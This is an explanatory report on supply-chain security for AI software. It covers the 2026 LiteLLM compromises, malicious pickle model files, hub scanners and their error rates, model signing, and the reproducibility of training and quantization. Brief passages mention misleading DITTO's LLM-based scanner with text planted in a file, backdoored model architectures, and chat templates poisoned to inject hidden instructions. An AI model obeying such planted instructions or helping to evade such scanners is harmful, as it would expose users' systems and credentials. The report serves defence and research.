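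These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages across six ecosystems. The projects that operators choose contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on add another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

The stack is an illustration, not a random sample, and few applications would contain all of it. The bicycle shop doesn't train models, so it needs none of the training software. Shared infrastructure such as container and monitoring tools accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, and large websites use much of it too. However, the package count is too low for C and C++ projects, because the researchers did not trace those projects' transitive dependencies. The researchers measured how much software there is to protect, but not how well AI projects protect it, such as how many pin their packages or use versions with known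 vulnerabilities.

### March 2026: a stolen upload token

LiteLLM is better evidence about protection, because attackers compromised it twice in seven months and its maintainers strengthened their defences in between. It is an open-source gateway library of the kind the shop's assistant uses. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* put the library's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

The March attack began on March 19, when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Aqua's vulnerability scanner, Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier intrusion but had not revoked all the old ones at the same time, which may have let the group keep its access. LiteLLM's build job ran Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the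 job's script installed the newest version without pinning it or comparing a checksum, so it installed the malicious one.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identifies two further weaknesses. All steps of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries, so the compromised scanner could read those credentials. On March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 soon afterwards.

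Both versions stole cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and other secrets. Version 1.82.8 also included a .pth file, which Python can execute whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if the application never loaded LiteLLM. Turning off install scripts would not have helped. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware after the package crashed in his code editor. PyPI quarantined both versions about 40 minutes after the attack began. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

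The incident reports don't support Cesarano and Monperrus's use of this attack as an example of a compromised build system that inserts malicious code while producing valid signatures. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggested that the attacker bypassed the official build workflows and uploaded directly to PyPI. The security advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) also describes an exposed token followed by two uploads. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) noted that the official GitHub repository had no matching release. The maintainers began signing their container images only after the attack, and they were still moving to trusted publishing at the end of March.

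Some uncertainty remains, because the investigation was still active when LiteLLM published its notice, and Help Net Security mentioned that the attackers had pushed malicious workflows. But none of these reports describes a validly signed malicious release. Cesarano and Monperrus's description fits the October attack much better, although that attack happened about six months after their paper.

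### October 2026: the official pipeline

By October, LiteLLM published through a private repository and a trusted publisher, and signed its container images. Only an account tied to one particular laptop in the company's office could publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the maintainers' root-cause analysis. Together, the two accounts give the following sequence:

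1. On May 27, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM product went into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On October 10, the attacker used this key to enter the product's systems and extract a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave access to all of its repositories.
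3. The attacker added workflows that leaked secrets, and obtained similar tokens for two engineers.
4. In the week of the attack, the team relaxed the laptop rule so that engineers could ship fixes to customers every day. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them.
5. On October 21, the attacker turned off the protection on the release branch, installed an altered workflow, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The attacker then deleted the workflow logs.

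The altered workflow took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. In their first updates, the maintainers said the stolen tokens had come from log files, and early press reports repeated this. The maintainers have since described parts of those updates as inaccurate or incomplete.

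PyPI offered the release for less than two hours. In March, users of the official container image had been safe because the image pinned its dependencies. In October, the malicious image was available for about two and a half hours, including under the tags "latest" and "main-stable", which always point to a recent version. Operators who pulled either tag could receive the malware without choosing to upgrade.

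The attack also showed that trusted publishing doesn't always protect against compromised developer accounts. At LiteLLM, the stolen accounts had enough permissions to change the trusted workflow and approve its output. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide released after the March incident by Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, overstated the protection when it claimed that Mozilla.ai's use of trusted publishing prevents anyone from publishing a malicious package through a compromised account.

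### Checks that would have caught the two releases

The two attacks left different evidence, so they would have failed different checks:

| Check by the user | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Install only from an existing lockfile | Blocks the malware, unless someone updated the lockfile during the attack | Same |
| Wait one day before accepting a new release | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
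| Verify the signature on the container image | Not relevant, because the official image was clean | Passes |
| Require an upload through the trusted publisher | Fails, but earlier genuine releases would probably fail too | Passes |
| Compare the source repository in the image's build record with the genuine one | Not relevant, because the official image was clean | Reveals the lookalike |
| Compare the package's contents with the official source | Reveals the added code | Reveals the added files |

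The most useful clue in October was in the container image's provenance, the record of how it was built. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that this record named Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A program comparing that name with the expected one would catch the hyphen, which a person might overlook.

Comparing the package with its source would have revealed the tampering both times. In March the malicious code was absent from the repository, and in October the official source tag for 1.107.0 was clean while the package contained extra startup files. The Mozilla.ai guide recommends unpacking a package and comparing it with the tagged source. After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers compared their releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding Git commits. Few teams could do this by hand for a thousand dependencies, and compiled files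 are hard to compare with source code unless the build is reproducible.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23 and switched to Sigstore's keyless signing starting with a development release in November (LiteLLM, 2026). Keyless signing would probably not have exposed the October release, because the job ran in the official pipeline and the certificate would have said so.

### Records that help after an attack

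Attestations can help investigators even if nobody checked them during installation. In December 2024, an attacker published malicious versions of Ultralytics, the Python package for a popular family of computer-vision models. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reported that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 installed a cryptocurrency miner. The company behind the package removed them and released a clean 8.3.43, but users soon reported that 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were also malicious.

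Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the project used trusted publishing and attestations, which let responders audit the malicious activity during and after the attack. Besides provenance, PyPI accepts a simpler publish attestation, which identifies only the trusted publisher that uploaded a file. Investigators can use both to determine which releases came through the official workflow and trace those releases to a specific commit. These records become more valuable when an attacker deletes the project's own logs, as happened at LiteLLM.

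An earlier attack on PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training and running models, exploited the way pip chooses where to download a package. PyTorch's nightly test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project hosted on its own index. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and for several days pip installed that copy for Linux users who requested the nightly build. The attack did not affect the stable releases. A recorded hash of the genuine torchtriton would have made pip reject the malicious copy, but people who install nightly builds usually want the newest files, so they have little reason to record hashes.

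### Why attackers target gateways

A LiteLLM gateway often has access to an API key for each model provider, along with database passwords and cloud credentials. An attacker who compromises the gateway can collect these without breaking into any of the providers. The October malware tried to read the database table where a LiteLLM server stores provider credentials, but this does not prove that it succeeded on any particular server.

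Criminals can also easily make money from stolen model keys by running models at the victim's expense or selling the access to others, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports two cases that the security company Wiz traced after break-ins at platforms that host AI applications. In both, someone tested the stolen key within 30 minutes. One key later received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, roughly 90% successful, and the other received about 1.7 million in 13 hours. Wiz estimated the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices. These keys came from hosting platforms, not LiteLLM, but the October attacker seems to have had the same purpose. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models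 they could reach.

Many organisations may not know that they run a gateway. Agent frameworks and other AI tools can install LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, so a project could have received the March malware without listing LiteLLM in its manifest. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* gives the same warning about two critical flaws that Check Point Research found in the gateway. One let a user with the lowest level of access reach administrative functions and run code. The other let an attacker redirect requests to a different server and capture the provider keys. As with Log4j, an accurate SBOM would reveal these installations.

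Attackers often reach AI packages through the same campaigns that hit web packages. In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which spread mainly through npm, also compromised version 2.4.6 of mistralai, Mistral AI's Python client. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and does not install that client.

### How many projects pin their packages?

Download figures from the October attack give a rough estimate of what share of installations take the newest release. Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0 from PyPI before it was quarantined at 13:20 UTC, 101 minutes after the upload. The security company Socket put LiteLLM's usual traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or around 230,000 in 101 minutes. On these figures, about a fifth of the downloads during the attack were of the malicious version.

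The other four-fifths presumably requested older versions, but the share of projects that had pinned LiteLLM may be different, because another package may have ruled out the newest version and some build systems download the same files many times a day. The 49,000 figure also exceeds the number of victims, because mirrors and security scanners download new releases automatically. Traffic also varies with the time of day. Even so, the estimate suggests that thousands of machines accepted a release less than two hours old.

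Pinning also creates a risk if nobody revisits the pinned version. After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers told affected users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release that they had verified. The maintainers later disclosed a SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, in the part of the gateway that checks API keys. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, according to *Security Update* by Dholakia and Jaffer. A team that stayed on 1.82.6 was safe from the March malware but exposed to this flaw. The flaw has an ordinary CVE number, CVE-2026-42208, so the same scanners that check a website's packages can detect it.

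LiteLLM's maintainers now plan to give patches for the most severe flaws to organisations with access to a private registry before releasing the patches and advisories publicly. Their reason is that attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public patch how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. Until the advisory is public, a scanner will not report the flaw to anyone who installs LiteLLM from PyPI.

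## What happens when a downloaded model file contains malicious code?

Some model files contain code as well as numbers, and malicious code can run with the application's permissions as soon as the application loads the model. On the bicycle shop's server, such code could read customers' orders or steal the credentials that let the assistant start refunds. The shop's lockfile doesn't protect against this, because it lists only packages, and the assistant's model comes separately from Hugging Face.

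### Pickle files

To share a trained model, a developer must save the objects in memory to a file, a step called serialization. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. It can store almost any Python object, and PyTorch has long used it for checkpoints.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python runs one by one to rebuild the stored objects. Most instructions do something simple, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. One kind imports a function by name, and another calls an imported function with values from the file. Ordinary models need both, for example to create an array of the right shape. An attacker can use the same two instructions to import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of their choice. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

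Malicious models appear on public hubs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found 91 of them during three months of monitoring Hugging Face.

### Loading scripts

Other repositories contain code openly, as Python scripts next to the weights. A new model may have a design that the standard libraries don't support yet, so its makers supply the code that builds it. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open reasoning model, came with such scripts. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these scripts if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option, and they can then do anything the user's own programs can do.

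*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, another large hub, and all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub relied on custom code. Developers created 4,898 such repositories on Hugging Face in April 2025, the most in any month of the three years studied.

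Siddiq and colleagues also ran tools that look for careless programming. One of them, Bandit, reported a weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were uses of "assert", a minor style issue. The scanners that hubs use for model files reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. These scanners mainly inspect serialized files, so this result is weak evidence that the scripts are safe. Users can at least read a script before allowing it to run, which is hardly possible with a pickle file of several gigabytes.

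### What safetensors removes

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed for weights, contains no instructions to execute. A header at the start of the file lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the loading program copies the numbers that follow into memory. GGUF, the format of the shop's quantized model, also stores data instead of instructions. A malformed file could still exploit a bug in the program that reads it, but that is an ordinary software flaw that the program's maintainers can fix for everyone.

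A safetensors file contains only weights, so the code that builds the model has to come from somewhere else. Code from an established library carries the same risk as any other package. If the code is a script in the model's repository, safetensors offers no protection against it. The format also cannot show who made the weights or whether they contain a backdoor.

Developers have had more trouble securing formats that store a complete model without pickle. Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, both describe the model's structure in JSON, a plain text format, which the library turns back into Python objects on loading. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in Keras and Skops that each let a crafted file run code. The maintainers fixed all six. Google's security team had declined to act on one of them, and told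 the researchers that it did not consider Keras's "safe mode" reliable enough to be a security boundary.

### How common pickle still is

Only a minority of new, popular models now use pickle, but the format remains in wide use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The most popular such file came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. NVIDIA and IBM had also published some.

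The figure excludes models from before July 2025, many of which date from when pickle was the usual format. It is also a share of repositories, not downloads. A repository can offer the same weights in both formats, so users of those 929 repositories may not always load the pickle file.

Several libraries now refuse the riskiest operations unless the user asks for them:

| Library | Default | Remaining risk |
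|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Since version 2.6 (January 2025), reads pickle files in a restricted mode that accepts arrays and a short list of other types | The user can turn the restriction off |
| Transformers | Does not run a repository's loading scripts | The user can allow them |
| Keras | Safe mode blocks Python functions stored inside the model | Before version 3.11.3, safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format |
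| scikit-learn | Pickle-based files load without restriction | The user has to choose a safer format, such as Skops or ONNX |
| TensorFlow | Its SavedModel format loads without restriction | TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted models |

Restrictions also stop harmless models from loading. PickleBall, a research tool that limits what a pickle file may import, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. These included 36 of 51 YOLO models, a popular family for recognising objects in images. Users can often get past such an error by changing one option.

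New defaults apply only to people who upgrade. After Keras 3.9 fixed the first of the six flaws, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer releases, according to Digregorio and colleagues. They also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With Keras's safe mode off, 83% worried that a shared model might run code, compared with 15% when it was on. The survey was small and they recruited partly through social media, but the answers suggest that an option's name can reassure people more than its protection justifies.

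### How the hub's scanners work

*Malware Scanning* explains that Hugging Face scans every file each time someone commits a change to a repository. It uses ClamAV, a general malware scanner, and PickleScan, which lists the functions that a pickle file imports and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous names. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, supply other scanners. Users see the most severe result from any scanner, in a label that Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes as a little tag next to the file. Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning at the other four hubs they examined, including Kaggle and PyTorch Hub.

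The lists cause false alarms because a function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another, and a scanner that checks only names treats both uses alike. YOLO models, for instance, use Python's getattr function, which fetches part of an object by name, to rebuild the part of the network that detects things in images. An attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous.

A scanner can miss a harmful file because its list of dangerous functions is incomplete, because it unpacks the file differently from the library that later loads it, or because it doesn't support the format. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but that the hub had not marked as unsafe. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the models looked more like a test of a new technique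 than an active attack.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the hub's scanners with Hugging Face's permission. Several weeks after the flaws in Keras and Skops became public, they uploaded seven files that opened a command shell when loaded and four harmless Keras files. The hub marked four of the seven harmful files "Unsafe" and never gave one a final label. It marked the other two "Safe" because they were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. It also marked two of the four harmless files "Unsafe" because they contained small embedded functions that did nothing.

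### Error rates

Qin and colleagues compared their own scanner, DITTO, with three existing ones on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based files. ModelScan is Protect AI's open-source scanner, and Fickling is Trail of Bits' tool.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
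| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that a scanner could read. None of the three existing scanners could read seven of the malicious files, so PickleScan's 0% is too favourable. The false-alarm rates do not represent the hub as a whole, because the researchers took many of the harmless files from those that Hugging Face had failed to scan and others from those it had labelled "unsafe".

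Malicious files are rare, so even a moderate rate of false alarms makes a warning hard to act on. If one pickle file in a thousand were malicious, PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files for every malicious one, at the false-alarm rate in the table. In Qin and colleagues' sample of popular repositories, Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 pickle-based files and labelled 34% of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected those 21 by hand and found that all were harmless.

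Harmless models can receive these labels too. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, asked how to report what they believed was a false alarm. A reply pointed them to Hugging Face's disclaimer that its lists are a best effort and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

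DITTO raises fewer false alarms because it examines how a file uses each function. It lets the normal library open the file, intercepts the pickle instructions and simulates them without carrying out the risky ones. It then removes routine steps from the record and asks a large language model whether the rest looks like ordinary model loading. This takes about four seconds per file, while the other scanners take a quarter of a second or less.

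The result depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them simple attack demonstrations that did no real harm. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this, but its developers acknowledge that more sophisticated attempts might succeed. The developers also built the benchmark themselves, so independent tests may produce worse results.

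### Flagged models in public code

Most research on malicious models has counted files on hubs. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked at who uses them. They started with the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. The flags covered code that can run during loading, unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model, and backdoors in the model's architecture. The researchers then searched for the models' names elsewhere:

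| Where flagged models appeared | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in public GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Places in the code that name one | 21,313 |
| GitHub repositories that contain those places | 5,040 |
| Software packages from repositories that name one | 185 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
| Applications on Hugging Face that refer to one | 1,239 |

Most of the packages were container images. One sentiment classifier, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications and had more than 655,000 downloads. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it.

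A model flagged in one company's database may not be malicious. The most frequently named model on the list, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny test model that belongs to Hugging Face. The flagged model with the most derivatives is Ultralytics' YOLO11, with 100 of the 419. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 file that all three existing scanners had flagged and found that it used getattr only for normal loading. Nguyen and colleagues say the sentiment classifier was flagged for possible code execution through pickle, but they identify no harmful code in it. Their counts therefore measure how far flagged models have spread, and the number of malicious ones could be much smaller.

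Code that names a model also does not necessarily run it. To see what developers do with flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They converted each file into a graph of the program's structure and data flow, marked the flagged model's name, and searched for the most frequent patterns around it. The patterns fell into four groups, in which developers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, passed it through a function of their own, or used it inside a condition. The conditions dealt with practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

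The search kept at most the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, so it could have missed a few projects that check their models. A team might also run these checks outside the Python code, for example in a deployment script. But if the checks were common in application code, the search should have found them.

The researchers also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that might trigger the reported problem, and judged 553 of them unsafe. That figure is probably too high for up-to-date software, because they counted some calls as unsafe when the developer had simply relied on a default protection. These included 16 Keras calls, where safe mode is on by default, and PyTorch calls, where restricted mode has been the default since version 2.6. Their judgement holds for projects that still run older versions and for code that deliberately turns a protection off,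 including 48 places that allowed a repository's loading scripts to run.

### Removal and warnings

When an attacker publishes a malicious npm or PyPI package, the registry takes it down, often within hours, as npm did with the axios releases. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, by contrast, describes a warning on the repository and advises the owner to delete the suspicious file, which an owner who uploaded malware on purpose has no reason to do. Hugging Face can also remove content itself, but the page sets no deadline for either step.

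The difference is greater for people who have already downloaded the file. After a registry removes a package, a public advisory usually remains, so a dependency scanner can still alert projects that installed it, although advisory records have gaps. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models have no mature equivalent. Protect AI's database is public, but the usual loading functions don't check it, so they don't warn developers who load a flagged model.

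Hugging Face tells repository owners that once they delete a suspicious file, the repository will appear as safe again. If the volunteer who made the shop's quantized model deleted a malicious file, the shop would still have its copy but would see no warning if it later visited the repository.

A warning about one model is also unlikely to carry over to models derived from it. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier, only four had switched to safetensors, while 20 still used the older pickle-based format. Most of the 24 had no scan results. Nguyen and colleagues propose model vulnerability records that would automatically follow the links from a model to those derived from it.

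## Can a user verify where a model came from?

People who call a model "verified" may mean that its file contains no malicious code, that it came from the developer it is attributed to, or that its weights match those the developer released. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a file without malicious code may still be a forgery or contain different weights.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it would tell the bicycle shop |
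|---|---|---|
| These bytes came from this publisher | A valid signature from an identity that the user expects | The volunteer released this exact quantized file |
| This process produced them | An independent repetition with an identical result, or a trustworthy record of the process | The file is a faithful conversion of the original model |
| They behave as described | Tests of the model | The assistant answers questions about bicycle parts as well as the description promises |

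None of these claims implies another. For example, the volunteer could alter the weights and sign the altered version, and the signature would be valid. A faithful conversion of a badly trained model still gives bad answers.

### Signing a model

A signature on a model supports only the claim about its publisher. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the foundation that also maintains SLSA. A large model is usually a folder of files, so OMS puts one signature on the whole set. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure with four main steps:

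1. The publisher's signing program calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file next to the model.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

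Changing one byte in any listed file makes the last step fail. Because the signature is a separate file, the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. The format also reuses existing parts. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest sits in a signed envelope, which sits in the bundle format Sigstore already used.

Publishers can sign models with their own keys and certificates or with Sigstore's short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, recommends Sigstore as the default. As with packages, the user has to tell the tool which identity to expect.

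Hashing takes longer for models than for packages. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model, and they propose using the graphics processor instead. The delay matters to a company that starts new servers all day, but hardly to a shop that installs one small quantized model.

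### Who signs and who checks

The chip maker NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model of its own in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, an undated page on NVIDIA's development practices describes signing as under way, with complete coverage as an eventual goal. That page may be older, or it may also count models that other companies publish in the catalogue. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it too.

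Checking a signature is less automatic than signing. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares the checksums of downloaded files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that requires the user to install another tool. A checksum can detect a damaged download, but it is only as trustworthy as its source.

Servers that download models automatically have the same weakness. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that some publishers sign their models, but that operators still have to set up the check on the download path by hand, although add-ons exist for checking at deployment. Sigstore proposed that hubs verify each signature at upload and show the result on the model's page. Users could then trust the hub or repeat the check themselves. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing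 ML Artifacts* (2026) also leaves users to decide which rules to enforce, on the grounds that this makes it easier to react to a compromise. In practice, a user who makes no decision gets no protection. OMS passes the first two tests of maturity, a specification and working tools, but not yet those of wide use and checking by the installer.

A publisher can also sign too few of a model's files. Many chat models come with a template, a short piece of code that arranges the conversation into the form the model expects. An attacker who changes the template can add hidden instructions to every conversation without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign only some files, such as the weights, and people keep editing templates and settings afterwards. Its attack works under that practice but fails if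 the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies all of it when running the model. The gap comes from how people use signatures, since the OMS format can cover every file.

### How many models carry a signature?

Before OMS, the usual way to sign anything on Hugging Face was to sign commits. The hub stores each model in a Git repository, and contributors can sign each change with a PGP key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) examined a snapshot of 63,182 model repositories from August 2022 and found signed commits in only 132 of them (0.21%). Users could seldom rely on the publisher's account name instead, because only 199 of the hub's 6,243 organisations had proved that they controlled the web domain they claimed.

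*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) gives a newer count, covering 2023, that compares Hugging Face with registries for other kinds of software. It includes only projects with at least five versions or, on Hugging Face, five commits.

| Registry | What maintainers sign | Signed in 2023 | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
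| Docker Hub (container images) | Image tags | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.06% | 23.9% |

For Hugging Face, the last row represents about 1,240 signed commits out of 2.02 million, and 296 of the signed commits had a valid signature. Jiang and colleagues' 0.21% is a share of repositories, while Schorlemmer and colleagues' 0.06% is a share of commits, so the lower figure doesn't show that signing declined. Both counts predate OMS, so they don't measure how many publishers have adopted it.

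Even a valid signed commit gives users little to check. It authenticates one set of changes, and unsigned changes may come before or after it. Hugging Face also does not publish contributors' public keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues asked the company for access to them, but it declined, so they had to rely on the "verified" label on its website.

The comparison suggests that a registry's rules affect signing more than anything else the researchers examined. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. On PyPI, the signing rate fell after the registry removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing. Neither the SolarWinds attack nor the government guidance that followed noticeably affected signing on any of the registries. Docker Hub's built-in tool prevented faulty signatures, but few people used it.

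Maintainers who start signing tend to continue. Outside Maven Central, a release was roughly 40 times as likely to be signed if an earlier release of the same project had been. Part of this difference may reflect which maintainers care about security. The researchers couldn't assign maintainers to registries at random, so their results show correlations. Still, Hugging Face had no policy on signing during the study, and its signing rate was the lowest of the four registries.

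### Why repeating a training run gives different weights

For ordinary software, a reproducible build can confirm that a program was built the way its developer claims. This rarely works for training a large model, even if the developer publishes everything and an independent party follows the instructions exactly.

One reason is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after most operations, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first, then adding the large number, gives 16,777,218.

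Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. A graphics processor divides each long sum among many small units, and for some operations it combines the partial results in whatever order the units finish. Another type of processor may divide the sum differently, and a new driver or mathematical library may use a different method for the same operation. Each difference in rounding is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences accumulate over thousands of steps. The developer can reuse the random numbers that decide, for example, the order of the training examples, but this doesn't keep the rounding the same.

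Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how hardware affects a much simpler calculation. Some publishers run a model over a sample text before quantizing it, and record which weights matter most in a file called an importance matrix. Liu and Tsai repeated this calculation for a small model, using the same text and the software version that the publisher had stated. None of the file's 186 entries had exactly the same importance values as in the published file, and the typical difference was about 0.0055%. Results also differed between two types of processor. The calculation involved no training, so errors could not build up from step to step.

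Repeating a training run will therefore usually produce a different hash whether or not the developer told the truth about the original run, so comparing hashes can't show whether the developer lied. An outsider would also need the training data, which developers often don't publish, and enough money to train the model again. Attested and repeatable training are attempts to get around these problems.

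### What happens when a model is quantized

Quantization takes far less work than training, and an outsider could realistically repeat it. It also matters more to the bicycle shop than the original developer's signature, which covers the full-precision weights. The shop runs the volunteer's quantized copy, whose bytes are different. If the volunteer signed that copy, the shop would know who made it but not whether the conversion was faithful.

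Most GGUF files come from llama.cpp, a free program for running and converting models. It divides a model's weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. In a 4-bit file, a code can take only 16 values, so the choice of scale matters. For many formats, llama.cpp tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. If the publisher supplies an importance matrix, errors in some weights count more than others.

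This search is sensitive to rounding. Some processors can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round only at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the program rounds twice, because 1.0201 first becomes 1.02, and 0.0001 if it rounds once. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one llama.cpp picks, and therefore the stored codes. Whether the two operations are combined, which is called floating-point contraction, depends on the compiler that builds llama.cpp.

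### None of 198 had a complete record

Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers record enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two without GGUF weights. For each of the rest, they read the header of one file and searched the model card, which is the publisher's description of the model. A complete record needed four things: access to the full-precision weights, the importance matrix if the publisher had used one, the version of the conversion program, and the environment in which that program was built.

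None of the 198 repositories met the standard. None fully documented the environment, because the GGUF format has no field for it and no publisher described it fully on the card. Only 19 cards named the release of llama.cpp. The weights and any importance matrix were available, at least in principle, for 148 repositories. That figure is an upper limit, since for some models it counts the weights of the parent model instead of the fine-tuned version that the publisher quantized.

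The zero measures missing records, so an outsider who guesses the environment correctly may still be able to rebuild a file. To see how often this could work, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of bartowski's repositories. These cases were unusually favourable because bartowski had released the full-precision weights and the importance matrix and had named the llama.cpp version. The files were 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four Qwen models.

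| Files | Rebuilt from the published information | With the missing settings, on x86 processors | With the missing settings, on ARM processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three newer models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three newer models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Older model, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Older model, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
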